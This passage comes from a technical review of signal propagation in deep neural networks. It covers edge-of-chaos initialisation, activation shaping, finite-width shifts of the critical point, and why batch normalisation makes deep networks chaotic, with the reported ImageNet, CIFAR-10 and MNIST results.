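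With this initialisation and tanh, Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers without batch normalisation or residual connections. The networks needed the same number of passes through the data regardless of depth. At 10,000 layers, test accuracy was 99 per cent on MNIST and 82 per cent on CIFAR-10. A 2,048-layer network with orthogonal but spatially uniform filters reached only about 70 per cent on CIFAR-10. Orthogonality also matters a great deal. In a 4,000-layer network on MNIST, orthogonal weights gave 95 per cent accuracy after 10,000 steps, while Gaussian weights of the same variance gave less than 60 per cent after 90,000.

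The extra depth did not improve the classifier, though. Test accuracy levelled off at tens or hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution, which would have required too much computation at 10,000 layers, reached 89.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections and batch normalisation probably select a better class of models as well as making deep networks trainable.

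### Shaping the activation function to the depth

Choosing σw² and σb² is only one way to make κL small. Martens and colleagues change the activation function instead, using a method they call Deep Kernel Shaping. They replace φ(z) with

γ (φ(αz + β) + δ)

and compute the four constants from the network's architecture before training. The set of functions the network can represent stays the same, because its weights and biases could absorb the constants.

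The constants must satisfy conditions on the correlation map of the whole network, which takes the correlation c of two inputs to the correlation of their outputs. The map must take 0 to 0, and its slope at c = 1 must equal ζ, which is set slightly above 1, for example to 1.5. Two more conditions keep the signal size steady at 1.

These few conditions control the entire map because it is a power series, b₀ + b₁c + b₂c² + …, whose coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. The first condition makes b₀ zero. The slope at 1, ζ, equals b₁ + 2b₂ + 3b₃ + …, which is at least 2 − b₁, so b₁ is at least 2 − ζ. With ζ = 1.5, the linear coefficient b₁ is at least 0.5, however deep the network is. In a plain network of 100 layers, each layer then has a χ of about 1.004, very slightly on the chaotic side.

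Setting ζ to exactly 1 would make the network linear. Martens and colleagues warn against setting it too close to 1, because the parameters would then have to move far from their initial values before the network could compute anything nonlinear.

On ImageNet, their method let networks with residual connections but no normalisation train with ordinary SGD about as fast as standard networks. Plain networks, which have neither residual connections nor normalisation, needed a stronger optimiser such as K-FAC, which rescales each step using an approximation of the loss function's curvature. K-FAC was not enough without the shaping. The method worked even with the logistic sigmoid, but the trained networks generalised somewhat worse than the standard ones.

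Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, set out to close that gap. Deep Kernel Shaping does not fully work with ReLU, because scaling the input of a ReLU has the same effect as scaling its output, so one of the four constants is redundant. They switched to the leaky ReLU, which has a slope α instead of 0 for negative inputs. After rescaling to keep the signal size constant, its correlation map is

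f(c) = c + λ (f_ReLU(c) − c),  with λ = (1 − α)²/(1 + α²)

so each layer makes only a fraction λ of the change that a ReLU layer would make. A residual network with ReLU can have exactly the same map, if the shortcut carries a share 1 − λ of the squared signal. Zhang and colleagues choose α so that two inputs with correlation 0 leave the whole network with a correlation of 0.9 or 0.95. For a target of 0.9 in a plain network, α is about 0.43 at 50 layers, 0.57 at 100 and 0.84 at 1,000.

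For smooth functions, they keep χ = 1 and require the second derivative of each layer's correlation map at c = 1 to equal τ/L, with τ between 0.2 and 0.5. This derivative equals 2κ, so κL must be between 0.1 and 0.25, which is stricter than the value of about 1 that Hayou and colleagues recommend.

The table gives their ImageNet accuracies, in per cent, after 90 passes through the data. All the networks without residual connections started from Delta-Orthogonal weights.

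| Network | 50 layers, K-FAC | 50 layers, SGD | 101 layers, K-FAC | 101 layers, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, with batch normalisation | 76.4 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Plain, ReLU on the edge of chaos | 72.6 | 63.7 | 71.8 | 41.6 |
| The same with batch normalisation | 72.8 | 72.6 | 67.6 | 43.4 |
| The same with layer normalisation | 72.7 | 58.1 | 72.0 | 28.6 |
| Plain, tailored leaky ReLU | 74.6 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 70.0 |

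With SGD, the ReLU network on the edge lost 22 points going from 50 to 101 layers, while the tailored network lost only one. Normalisation without residual connections did not rescue either of the 101-layer ReLU networks trained with SGD. After 180 passes with K-FAC, the tailored network was 0.6 points behind the residual network at 50 layers and 1.7 points behind at 101. Shaping removed the damage that depth does to a plain network, but even with K-FAC the tailored network was no better at 101 layers than at 50.

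Part of the gap between the optimisers comes from the batch size of 1,024, which is too large for SGD in these networks. With batches of 512, SGD reached 72.7 per cent at 50 layers, and it caught up with K-FAC after a little over twice as many passes through the data.

The starting value of the slope α matters more than whether the network can adjust it during training. Networks that learned the slope from a start at 0 or 0.25 reached 72.5 and 73.6 per cent at 50 layers with K-FAC, compared with 74.6 per cent for the fixed, computed slope. The tailored leaky ReLU has a smaller advantage over Deep Kernel Shaping, an older method that reached 74.3 per cent in the same setting. With SGD, Deep Kernel Shaping did slightly better than the tailored leaky ReLU, reaching 71.8 per cent with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU.

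The comparison for tanh is less reliable. Tailored tanh networks reached 73.1 per cent at 50 layers with K-FAC, against 70.6 for tanh on the edge of chaos. But the setting that Zhang and colleagues report for the edge-of-chaos network, σw = 1.302 and σb = 0.02, is well inside the chaotic phase. At this weight variance the edge is near σb = 0.2, so either 0.02 is a misprint or the baseline was unfairly weak. They also report that settings designed for dynamical isometry did even worse on ImageNet. The large speed-ups on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to harder tasks, where starting with a nearly linear network could be a handicap.

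### Mixing two activation functions

Lesser and Chowdhury look for a smooth network that preserves the signal size as ReLU does. They permanently assign each neuron either tanh or Swish at random. In a wide layer, the mean square of the outputs is then the weighted average of the two functions' mean squares, with no cross terms.

For small signals the mean squares are

- tanh: E[φ²] ≈ q − 2q²
- Swish: E[φ²] ≈ q/4 + (3/16)q²

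When σb² = 0 and the linear terms alone would preserve the signal, it decays with depth in a tanh network and grows in a Swish network because their quadratic terms have opposite signs. In a network that mixes the two, these terms cancel if the fraction of Swish neurons is 32/35, or about 0.91. ReLU cannot balance tanh in this way because its quadratic term is zero, so adding any tanh neurons to a ReLU network makes the signal decay.

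The balance shifts at larger signals. In simulations with 500 neurons per layer and inputs of signal size 1, the signal stayed constant over 20 layers at a Swish fraction of about 0.83. Both susceptibilities were close to 1 there, but they cannot both be exactly 1. The formula for the critical line, σb² = q* − E[φ²]/E[φ′²], also holds for mixtures, and an inequality that Hayou and colleagues proved implies that its right-hand side is positive for any smooth nonlinear function with φ(0) = 0 and q* > 0. A mixture without biases that keeps its signal size constant must therefore have χ slightly above 1.

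The training experiments provide little evidence about depth. Lesser and Chowdhury trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. On both, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate mixture, which was closer to the predicted fraction on MNIST. By their analysis, however, shallow networks should gain little from tuning the fraction, because deviations from constant signal size build up only over many layers. The benefit may come from having two kinds of neuron rather than from criticality.

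A test with corrupted labels supports the same conclusion. Networks with four hidden layers were trained on Fashion-MNIST with random labels assigned to half of the training images. All of them eventually memorised the false labels. Networks with intermediate mixtures of Swish and tanh neurons reached their best test accuracy sooner than those made mostly of Swish neurons, and their accuracy then declined more slowly than that of networks made mostly of tanh neurons.

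## How finite width moves the edge of chaos

The formula for χ replaces an average over the N neurons of a layer with its expected value. In a finite layer, the average differs from its expected value by a relative amount of order 1/√N, so the layer multiplies a small squared distance by a random factor. Over many layers, the product of these factors can be far from the infinite-width prediction.

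### A random walk in the logarithm of the distance

Let D be the squared distance per neuron between two nearby inputs in one particular network. One layer changes ln D by

s = ln σw² + ln[(1/N) Σⱼ φ′(zⱼ)² ηⱼ²]

where ηⱼ is the difference between the two pre-activations at neuron j, scaled to unit variance. At infinite width the bracket equals E[φ′²] and every step equals ln χ. At finite width the steps vary, so ln D performs a random walk. Caesar writes the variance that the walk gains per layer as b₁/N, where b₁ is about 4 for tanh networks on the edge of chaos. After L layers the variance is b₁L/N, so the accumulated noise depends on the ratio of depth to width. With 100 layers of 64 neurons, ln D has a standard deviation of about 2.5, which corresponds to a factor of 12 in the squared distance.

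Random factors also make the typical network differ from the average over networks. In Caesar's example, each layer multiplies D by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the average of D over many networks stays constant. But most networks get about as many 1.1s as 0.9s, and each pair multiplies D by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. In a typical network, D falls to 61 per cent of its starting value after 100 layers and to 0.7 per cent after 1,000. The average stays constant because D grows in a few networks with an excess of 1.1s.

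Anyone who trains a single network will probably draw a typical one, which is critical only if the average of ln D, rather than the average of D, stays constant.

The noise also differs between inputs. Caesar sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 tanh networks with 200 layers of 64 neurons, exactly on the infinite-width edge. Differences between networks accounted for 40 per cent of the variance of ln D, and differences between pairs within a network accounted for the rest. The two inputs moved closer together in 93 per cent of cases.

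### An exact result for leaky ReLU

*Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) proves limit theorems for leaky ReLU networks with fixed width and no biases. As the number of layers L grows, the logarithm of the signal's length divided by L converges to a constant λ, the Lyapunov exponent. The logarithm's fluctuations around λL become Gaussian, with a standard deviation proportional to √L. Mean-field theory instead fixes the depth and takes the width to infinity.

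He initialisation, adjusted for the slope α on the negative side, keeps the expected squared length constant at every width. The exponent λ is nevertheless negative. For α = 0.1 it is −0.82 at width 2, −0.19 at width 8, −0.020 at width 64 and −0.001 at width 1,024. A hundred layers of 64 neurons therefore shrink a typical signal about sevenfold. In wide networks λ is close to −C/(4N), with

C = (5 − 2α² + 5α⁴)/(1 + α²)²

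The theorem fails for ReLU itself because all the neurons in a layer can be negative at once, which sets the signal to exactly zero.

Kogler and colleagues propose raising the weight variance until λ = 0. They tested this "Lyapunov initialisation" on MNIST with networks of 100 layers of 10 neurons, and it made successful training much more likely than the standard rules did. Since the random walk remains even at λ = 0, they also tried drawing about √L candidate networks and keeping the one whose output length was closest to 1. On MNIST this helped only early in training. It helped more in fitting a polynomial with networks of 60 layers of two neurons, where it lowered the loss after 10,000 steps from 0.63 to 0.22, compared with 3.18 for He initialisation.

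Caesar found no benefit from the same kind of correction in ReLU networks with 96 layers of 64 neurons. The width probably explains the difference. Rescaling all the weights of a ReLU network changes the size of its signals but not the angles between them. Under He initialisation, 100 layers of 10 neurons shrink the signal roughly a millionfold, so restoring its size matters a great deal, whereas at width 64 the signal shrinks less than tenfold.

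### Conflicting evidence on the critical point

For tanh and similar functions, calculations and simulations gave different answers on whether finite width moves the edge of chaos. In *The edge of chaos*, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021) used methods from quantum field theory to calculate finite-width corrections as an expansion in the ratio of depth to width. The corrections changed the depth scale but, contrary to their expectation, did not appear to move the critical point. They advised scepticism about this result because their expansion is valid only in part of the ordered phase and breaks down at the critical point. Caesar cites a second calculation, from 2026, that also showed no shift.

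Simulations by Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) imply that narrower networks need larger weights to become chaotic, although the team did not measure the shift of the edge itself. In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, they followed small differences through 100,000 layers of tanh networks at σb² = 0.09, where the infinite-width edge is at σw² = 1.95. In narrow networks the differences shrank at every weight variance tested. In wider networks the differences began to grow at some weight variance, which was close to the infinite-width value when the width was large. Caesar lists Vock and Meisel and *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* as further evidence that the edge shifts towards larger weights.

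In a single finite network, the boundary may not be a smooth line. D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation*, mapped the distance between two random inputs after 1,000 layers over a fine grid of weight and bias settings. At width 1,000, the maps resembled the infinite-width phase diagram. In narrower networks, the boundary was fractal, with structure at ever smaller scales, as was the boundary for gradients. Near the boundary between inputs that merge and inputs that don't, a tiny change in σw can change the outcome. The edge of chaos at finite width therefore has a definite position only when it is defined over many random networks, for example by requiring that ln D stay constant on average.

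### The size of the shift

Caesar calculates the average step of the random walk to order 1/N:

E[s] = ln χ + a₁/N

The main contribution to a₁ comes from the logarithm. Write the bracket in the formula for s as its expected value times 1 + ε, where ε has mean zero. Since ln(1 + ε) ≈ ε − ε²/2, the fluctuations lower the average logarithm by half the variance of ε. The ηⱼ are Gaussian with E[η⁴] = 3, so this variance is

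(3 E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1)/N

For a linear network it is 2/N, which gives a₁ = −1. For ReLU it is 5/N, which gives a₁ = −5/2 and agrees with the formula of Kogler and colleagues (their exponent is for the length, so it is half as large). With a curved activation function, fluctuations in the signal size and partial alignment between the signal and the difference of the two inputs make smaller contributions.

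Since a₁ is negative, the typical distance shrinks on the infinite-width edge. It stays constant only if ln χ equals −a₁/N, which requires χ to be slightly above 1. For tanh at σb² = 0.05, a₁ is −1.68 and the critical weight variance rises by 7.9/N. At width 64, the critical variance rises from 1.76 to 1.88.

The erf network on the edge, with q* = 0.5, has almost the same a₁ and b₁, and its critical weight variance rises by about 5.8/N. The first-order formulas give these values for 100 layers:

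| Width | Typical change in D on the infinite-width edge | Spread between networks (one standard deviation) | Critical σw² at σb² = 0.047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | × 0.07 | factor of 12 | 1.45 |
| 300 | × 0.57 | factor of 3.1 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | × 0.85 | factor of 1.9 | 1.37 |
| Infinite | × 1 | none | 1.36 |

Caesar tested the theory by simulating random networks without drawing weight matrices. When the weights are Gaussian and one layer is held fixed, the pre-activations of the next layer are exactly Gaussian, and their distribution depends only on three averages over the fixed layer. The simulation therefore only has to draw pairs of Gaussian numbers, and it is exact at any width. The measured drift of tanh networks agreed with a₁/N to within about two per cent at widths of 64 and 256. The measured shift of the edge agreed with the formula at widths of 256 and above, but at width 64 it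 was 0.14, compared with 0.12 from the formula.

The first-order formula fails near the corner (1, 0) of the phase diagram, because χ barely changes with the weight variance there. Without biases, the shift is of order 1/√N instead of 1/N. The critical weight variance for tanh is then 1.31 at width 64 and 1.13 at width 256.

With orthogonal weights, only the activation function makes D fluctuate. For tanh at σb² = 0.05, a₁ shrinks in magnitude from −1.68 to −0.51, and the measured shift is about a quarter of that with Gaussian weights. The theory is less accurate here, overestimating the drift and the shift by 15 to 20 per cent. Caesar could not find out why.

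Gradients follow the same random walk, because the Jacobian and its transpose have the same singular values. For vectors in random directions, the forward and backward passes therefore multiply squared length by factors with exactly the same distribution, at any width. The proof does not need the gradient independence assumption. Caesar checked this result in tanh networks of width 64 at σb² = 0.05. The median squared gradient 96 layers back from the output was 8 per cent of its output value on the infinite-width edge and 83 per cent on the finite-width edge.

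### Why the average shifts the other way

After many layers ln D is roughly Gaussian, with mean a₁L/N and variance b₁L/N on the infinite-width edge. The average of D itself is then about

exp((a₁ + b₁/2) L/N)

For tanh at σb² = 0.05, the sum a₁ + b₁/2 is −1.68 + 2.00 = 0.32. The average distance grows while the typical distance shrinks, so the average has its critical point at a smaller weight variance than infinite-width theory predicts. For ReLU the two terms are −5/2 and 5/2, which cancel. This agrees with the exact result that the expected squared gradient of a ReLU network is multiplied by χ at each layer, at any width.

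Caesar uses this difference to explain the dispute, since the perturbative calculations concern averages over networks and the simulations follow individual networks. A small shift is also hard to detect in the expansion. Moving the critical point by order 1/N multiplies distances by e^(cL/N), for some constant c, which at small L/N looks like an ordinary correction of size cL/N. The shift becomes recognisable only when the depth is comparable to the width, where the first few terms of the expansion no longer suffice.

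The direction of the average's shift is better established than its size. In the simulations of tanh networks with Gaussian weights and at least 64 neurons per layer, the average distance grew at every point tested on the infinite-width edge. But the growth rate times N ranged from about 0.1 to 0.8. The Gaussian estimate was also up to 50 per cent too high at small q*, because a few extreme networks dominate the average.

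### The compression budget

Finite width also affects the choice of q*, which sets the rate κ at which different input similarities converge. To measure the resulting loss of information, Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs, ranging widely in similarity, through the same random tanh network and tested how well the input similarity could be inferred from the output similarity. Convergence flattens the relationship between the two, and finite-width noise scatters the pairs around it. Caesar then treated the network as a noisy communication channel to express the result in bits per pair.

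At a depth of 40 layers, the information stayed constant along the edge up to a q* of 0.1 to 0.3 and then fell. The decline began when the network had compressed the range of 1 − c, measured as the ratio of the largest value to the smallest, by a factor of about e. This happens at κL ≈ 2, a limit Caesar calls the compression budget. It is looser than the limits on κL that Hayou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use. For tanh, it gives q* = 0.31 at 32 layers and 0.14 at 96.

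Below the budget, the information transmitted depends only on the ratio of width N to depth L, and for tanh networks it is close to ½ log₂(1 + 1.2 N/L). With 40 layers, a tanh network transmits about 0.8 bits per pair at width 64 and 2.0 bits at width 512, while a ReLU network transmits 0.4 and 1.2 bits at the same widths. The budget is an empirical value based on an approximate measure of information in untrained networks. A small set of training runs supports it, with accuracy highest between half the budget and the full budget.

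### Training tests of Crinit

Crinit first chooses q* from the compression budget and then places the network on the finite-width edge with that signal size:

σw² = e^(−a₁/N)/E[φ′²],  σb² = q* − σw² E[φ²]

If this would make the bias variance negative, Crinit uses the critical point without biases. It also scales the weights of the first layer so that the signal starts at q* instead of settling there over several layers. For leaky ReLU, it sets the slope to use the whole budget.

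Caesar trained networks of width 64 on MNIST for two passes through the data, without normalisation or residual connections. For each initialisation rule and depth, Caesar used a pilot to choose one of three learning rates, then trained 100 new networks at that rate. The table gives their mean test accuracy in per cent. LeCun's rule sets the weight variance to 1, as Glorot and Bengio's does at constant width.

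| Network | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, LeCun's rule | 94.4 | 71.3 |
| tanh, He initialisation | 93.9 | 56.7 |
| tanh, infinite-width edge at Crinit's q* | 95.1 | 89.3 |
| tanh, Crinit | 95.2 | 90.3 |
| tanh, orthogonal, infinite-width edge | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| tanh, orthogonal, Crinit | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| ReLU, He initialisation | 91.0 | 49.1 |
| Leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0 | 92.5 |

The leaky ReLU result at 96 layers leaves out 21 networks that diverged. At a lower learning rate, none diverged and accuracy was 91.1 per cent.

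The 1/N correction itself did not measurably change the final accuracy. At 96 layers, Crinit was 0.9 percentage points ahead of the uncorrected edge, with a standard error of 1.2 points. At 32 layers, a larger comparison with 1,000 networks for each rule gave final accuracies of 95.15 and 95.14 per cent. At that depth, the correction reduced the number of steps needed to reach 85 per cent training accuracy from 166 to 159. Most of Crinit's advantage over the standard rules comes from its choice of q* and its first layer.

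In experiments on Fashion-MNIST, much of Crinit's advantage came from its first layer, whose smaller weights change more relative to their size at each gradient step. In 12 comparisons with standard rules whose weight variance or slope Caesar had tuned, Crinit was more accurate in eight and statistically equal in four. With an ordinary first layer, it was more accurate in only two, statistically equal in nine and less accurate in one. Tuning the weight variance of tanh networks without biases gave 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the predicted critical value of 1.31. This supports the prediction only weakly, because a separate scan on MNIST at width 32 found flat accuracy from about 1.06 to 1.5.

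Reducing the noise helped far more than correcting for the drift. At 96 layers, networks with orthogonal weights on the uncorrected edge were five percentage points more accurate than networks with Gaussian weights and Crinit. At width 32 and 96 layers, Gaussian tanh networks did poorly with or without the correction, reaching 66.0 and 68.4 per cent. The 78 leaky ReLU networks with Crinit that did not diverge reached 89.4 per cent.

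### Scaling laws and absorbing states

Tamai and colleagues compare the edge of chaos with an absorbing phase transition. An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave, such as the extinction of an epidemic. The ordered state is absorbing because identical signals stay identical.

Physicists classify such transitions by their exponents. In infinitely wide networks with tanh or similar activation functions, the steady decorrelation 1 − c* grows in proportion to the distance from the edge on the chaotic side, and the depth scale ξc is inversely proportional to that distance on both sides. Both exponents are therefore 1, as in the mean-field theory of absorbing transitions. They follow from the second-order expansion of the correlation map, so at infinite width the analogy mainly restates known results in a common form.

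At finite width it gives something new. On the infinite-width edge, with m = 1 − c averaged over 10,000 networks, the curves for widths from 50 to 400 coincide when one plots N·m against L/N. Tamai and colleagues describe them by

dm/dl = −(μ/N) m − κm²

and fit μ ≈ 0.66 for tanh at σb² = 0.09. They suggest that a network needs a width of at least μL for infinite-width theory to describe it reasonably well. This is too lenient for a typical network. At 100 layers the rule asks for 66 neurons, but at about that width the typical squared distance in the erf network shrinks 14-fold on the infinite-width edge.

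The constant μ differs from the drift a₁ because μ describes an average over networks. It is consistent with the finding that the average distance grows, because that finding concerns inputs that are very close together. For inputs further apart, the term −κm² acts most strongly on the rare large distances that would otherwise keep the average high.

Caesar derives other exponents for the finite-width edge, where ln D has no drift. The probability that the distance stays above its starting value for more than n layers is proportional to 1/√n, as in a random walk without drift. The durations therefore follow a power law with exponent 3/2, and the excess of ln D over its starting value, summed across these layers, follows one with exponent 4/3. According to Caesar, the power laws in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* belong to this class, so random multiplication alone can produce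 them.

Convolutional networks with few channels appear to behave differently, because a difference between two inputs spreads only to neighbouring positions in each layer. Tamai and colleagues found that their simulations matched directed percolation, a standard model of activity that spreads locally and can die out. For one-dimensional inputs, the exponent is 0.28 instead of 1 for 1 − c*, and 1.73 for the depth scale. If this holds, the relevant ratio is L/n^1.58 instead of L/n, where n is the input length.

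The evidence for directed percolation is purely numerical. Tamai and colleagues took the exponents from the literature and chose the critical weight variance that made the curves coincide best. With ten channels, this variance was 1.98, slightly above the infinite-width value of 1.95, and some of the curves still deviated. Their explanation also assumes that the noise is proportional to the square root of the small distance m. In a fully connected network, each layer multiplies m by a random factor, so the noise is proportional to m. They give no derivation showing why convolutional layers should differ.

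## Why batch normalisation makes deep networks chaotic

In the networks described so far, the weight and bias variances determine whether training starts in the ordered phase, in the chaotic phase or on the edge between them. Batch normalisation removes this choice. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) showed that gradients explode at initialisation in deep fully connected networks with batch normalisation at every layer, whatever the two variances are and for practically every activation function in use. They studied networks without residual connections that normalise immediately before the activation function, with scale γ = 1 and shift β = 0.

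### A covariance matrix for the whole batch

Batch normalisation makes each example's output depend on the rest of its batch, so two signal sizes and one correlation no longer fully describe a pair of inputs. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) points out that each example's gradient also depends on the rest of the batch, which complicates privacy methods that limit the size of each example's gradient.

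For a batch of B examples, the theory therefore has to follow a B×B matrix Σ, whose entries are the covariances of the pre-activations for every pair of examples. Yang and colleagues treat normalisation and activation together as one function that turns the B values of a neuron into B new values. If h(a) is a neuron's pre-activation for example a and ĥ(a) is its normalised value, the covariance recursion becomes

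Σ_new(a,b) = σw² E[φ(ĥ(a)) φ(ĥ(b))] + σb²

where h is a Gaussian vector with covariance matrix Σ. Each entry now depends on all B examples through the mean and variance in ĥ.

The next normalisation removes the effect of both initialisation settings, σw² and σb². Subtracting the mean cancels the biases. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor in the weights, because that factor scales the pre-activations and their standard deviation equally. Yang and colleagues therefore set σw² = 1 and σb² = 0 without loss of generality.

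With common activation functions, Σ settles at a very simple matrix in which all examples have the same signal size q* and all pairs have the same correlation c*. For ReLU the values are

q* = 1/2 and c* ≈ 1/π − 1/(2(B − 1))

The normalised values of a neuron have a mean square of 1, and ReLU halves it, so q* = 1/2. In a large batch, the normalised values for two examples are almost independent. Each ReLU output has mean 1/√(2π), so the product of two outputs averages about 1/(2π), and dividing by q* gives c* ≈ 1/π. The small correction arises because the B centred values of a neuron add up to zero, which gives any two of them a correlation of −1/(B − 1).

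With ReLU and large batches, the correlations settle quickly, as each layer multiplies their deviation from c* by about 0.73. Differences in signal size between examples last much longer. Each layer multiplies them by about 1 − 2.3/B, where B is the batch size, which gives a depth scale of 28 layers for a batch of 64. In a large batch, normalisation divides every example by nearly the same number, and ReLU preserves ratios, so an example that starts out larger than the others stays larger for many layers.

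Yang and colleagues proved convergence to this symmetric matrix only for linear networks, and relied on simulations for ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh and the logistic sigmoid. With activation functions that grow fast enough, such as high powers of ReLU, a few examples instead end up with much larger activations than the rest, and the matrix splits into blocks. The theorem on exploding gradients assumes the symmetric case.

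### The gradient factor for large batches

The factor per layer is easy to derive for a large batch. At the fixed point, a neuron's pre-activation has a part shared by all examples and a part that is independent across examples. Centring removes the shared part, and rescaling gives the other part a variance of 1, so the activation function receives a standard Gaussian variable ζ.

The next layer's pre-activations have a mean square of σw² E[φ²] + σb². Of this, σw² E[φ]² + σb² comes from a component shared by all examples, which the next batch normalisation removes by subtracting the batch mean. The remaining variance is σw² Var[φ].

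Now take a small squared distance between two inputs. The activation function and the weights multiply it by σw² E[φ′²], as in a network without normalisation, and the next normalisation divides it by σw² Var[φ]. The weight variance cancels, leaving

χ = E[φ′(ζ)²] / Var[φ(ζ)]

Squared gradients grow by the same factor during backpropagation. They also pass through the batch mean and variance, but the effect of these paths becomes negligible as the batch size B grows.

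The Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of a function of a standard Gaussian variable by the mean square of its derivative. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains this as meaning that a function with a small gradient has a small variance. The inequality implies that χ is at least 1. Equality holds only for functions of the form ax + b, a result that *Gauss and the identity function* (2020) credits to Theophilos Cacoullos. Any nonlinear activation function therefore puts a deep batch-normalised network in the chaotic phase.

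An expansion of φ in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution, shows how far into the chaotic phase it lies. Let w_k be the share of the variance of φ(ζ) that comes from the polynomial of degree k. Differentiation multiplies the mean square of that polynomial by k, so

χ = w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃ + …

Since the shares add up to 1, χ is the average degree of the activation function. The exact theorem of Yang and colleagues has the same structure at every batch size, but it uses related polynomials instead of Hermite polynomials and a factor slightly larger than k.

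For ReLU, E[φ′²] is ½ and the variance is ½ − 1/(2π), so χ = π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467. This is the large-batch limit of the exact result. In *MimicNorm*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2020) separately obtained the same value for networks that normalise over the whole training set.

In an ordinary ReLU network with He initialisation (σw² = 2), the signal keeps its size and χ is 1. A fraction 1/π of that signal, about a third, is the positive mean of the ReLU outputs, which is the same for every input. Batch normalisation subtracts this mean and scales the remainder back up to full size. This magnifies differences between inputs by a factor of 1.467, which causes the explosion. Fei and colleagues found that subtracting the mean from each neuron's incoming weights gives the same χ without using the batch. In large batches, centring and rescaling are therefore enough to produce chaos without coupling between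 examples.

S-shaped functions such as tanh and erf have outputs with mean zero, so centring only cancels the biases. But in an unnormalised network with these activations, if the weight variance is above its value at the corner of the phase diagram, only biases can bring the network to the edge of chaos. For erf with standard Gaussian inputs, χ = 0.569/0.465 = 1.23, the same as in an unnormalised erf network with σw² = 2.15 and no biases. Batch normalisation in effect keeps the network on the zero-bias axis, where it is chaotic for any positive signal size.

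The same expansion gives the correlation map for large batches. If c is now the correlation between two inputs after centring, then

f(c) = w₁c + w₂c² + w₃c³ + …

The correlation map's slope is χ at c = 1 and w₁ at c = 0. An ordinary ReLU layer with He initialisation slightly raises a correlation of 0.9, but one with batch normalisation lowers it to 0.867. The next four layers lower it to 0.827, 0.778, 0.721 and 0.656, and after ten layers it is 0.30.

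### Batch size and the exact results

Batch size matters because the variance of a small batch fluctuates from neuron to neuron. The effect is easiest to isolate in a linear network, where χ is 1 for an infinite batch.

The B centred values of one neuron form a Gaussian vector in B − 1 dimensions. Normalisation divides this vector by its length. On the backward pass, it removes the part of the gradient that points along the vector, since stretching the vector does not change the output. This leaves on average a fraction (B − 2)/(B − 1) of the squared gradient. Normalisation also divides the squared gradient by the vector's squared length, relative to its mean. The average of the reciprocal is larger than the reciprocal of the average, and for a Gaussian vector in B − 1 dimensions it contributes a factor of (B − 1)/(B − 3). Multiplying the two gives the exact result for linear networks,

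χ = (B − 2)/(B − 3)

Neurons whose pre-activations lie close together across the batch amplify the gradient by more than the others reduce it. With a batch of three examples, the average amplification is infinite. With a batch of two, every neuron outputs +1 for one example and −1 for the other regardless of the inputs, so no gradient passes through. Yang and colleagues therefore assume a batch of at least four.

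The ReLU formula is longer:

χ = [(B − 1 + J′)/(1 − J) − 1] / (B − 3)

where J and J′ are the value and the slope of the ordinary ReLU correlation map, the one for He initialisation, at c = −1/(B − 1). The table gives both factors. Its last column converts the ReLU factor into a depth of 16ξ, with ξ = 1/ln χ, for comparison with the training experiments.

| Batch size | χ, linear | χ, ReLU | 16ξ for ReLU, in layers |
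|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.08 | 14 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.79 | 28 |
| 32 | 1.034 | 1.52 | 38 |
| 64 | 1.016 | 1.49 | 40 |
| 256 | 1.004 | 1.47 | 41 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1.467 | 42 |

Larger batches reduce the gradient explosion, but for ReLU, increasing the batch size beyond 32 examples reduces it little further. Almost all of the explosion that remains comes from the activation function.

Simulations of 200 ReLU networks with 1,000 neurons per layer matched these factors and the predicted gradient size at each depth. The calculation relies on the gradient independence assumption, which Yang's 2020 paper extended to batch normalisation.

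Mean-field theory also loses less accuracy at finite width when the network uses batch normalisation. *On Bridging the Gap between Mean Field and Finite Width* (2022) found that the error in the hidden representations then depends only on the width, not on the ratio of depth to width, because each normalisation moves the representations back towards the mean-field solution.

### Within a batch and between batches

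Batch normalisation keeps examples in the same batch distinguishable at any depth. The centred pre-activations of any two examples become almost orthogonal, whereas in an ordinary deep ReLU network they merge. Fei and colleagues illustrated the difference with 2,000 inputs in a 51-layer ReLU network. By the fiftieth layer, each neuron gave nearly the same value for every input without normalisation, but its values remained spread out when normalisation was used.

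Once all pairs of examples have the same correlation, the network has lost the information about which ones were similar. Two photographs of the same cat are then as far apart as a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a lorry.

A different kind of loss appears when the same example occurs in two batches. Yang and colleagues demonstrated it with a linear network and two batches of 64 points arranged in a circle, identical except for one point. Within each batch, the network could only stretch, rotate and shift the circle, so it remained an ellipse in every layer. But the two batches' ellipses grew less alike with depth. A change to one point slightly alters the mean and variance of every neuron, which slightly alters how the network transforms all 64 points, and later layers amplify the difference.

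The covariance between two batches provably decays exponentially towards a constant, which the centring then removes. For large batches, the decay factor per layer is w₁, the fraction of the activation function's variance that comes from its linear part, which is about 0.73 for ReLU. The decay is slowest in a linear network, where the factor is approximately 1 − 1/(2B) for batch size B. For a batch of 64, this is 0.992, which corresponds to a depth scale of about 126 layers.

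The circle example still decorrelates rapidly, probably because its points lie in a plane. Each neuron's 64 centred values depend on only two random numbers, so their variance fluctuates as strongly as in a batch of three.

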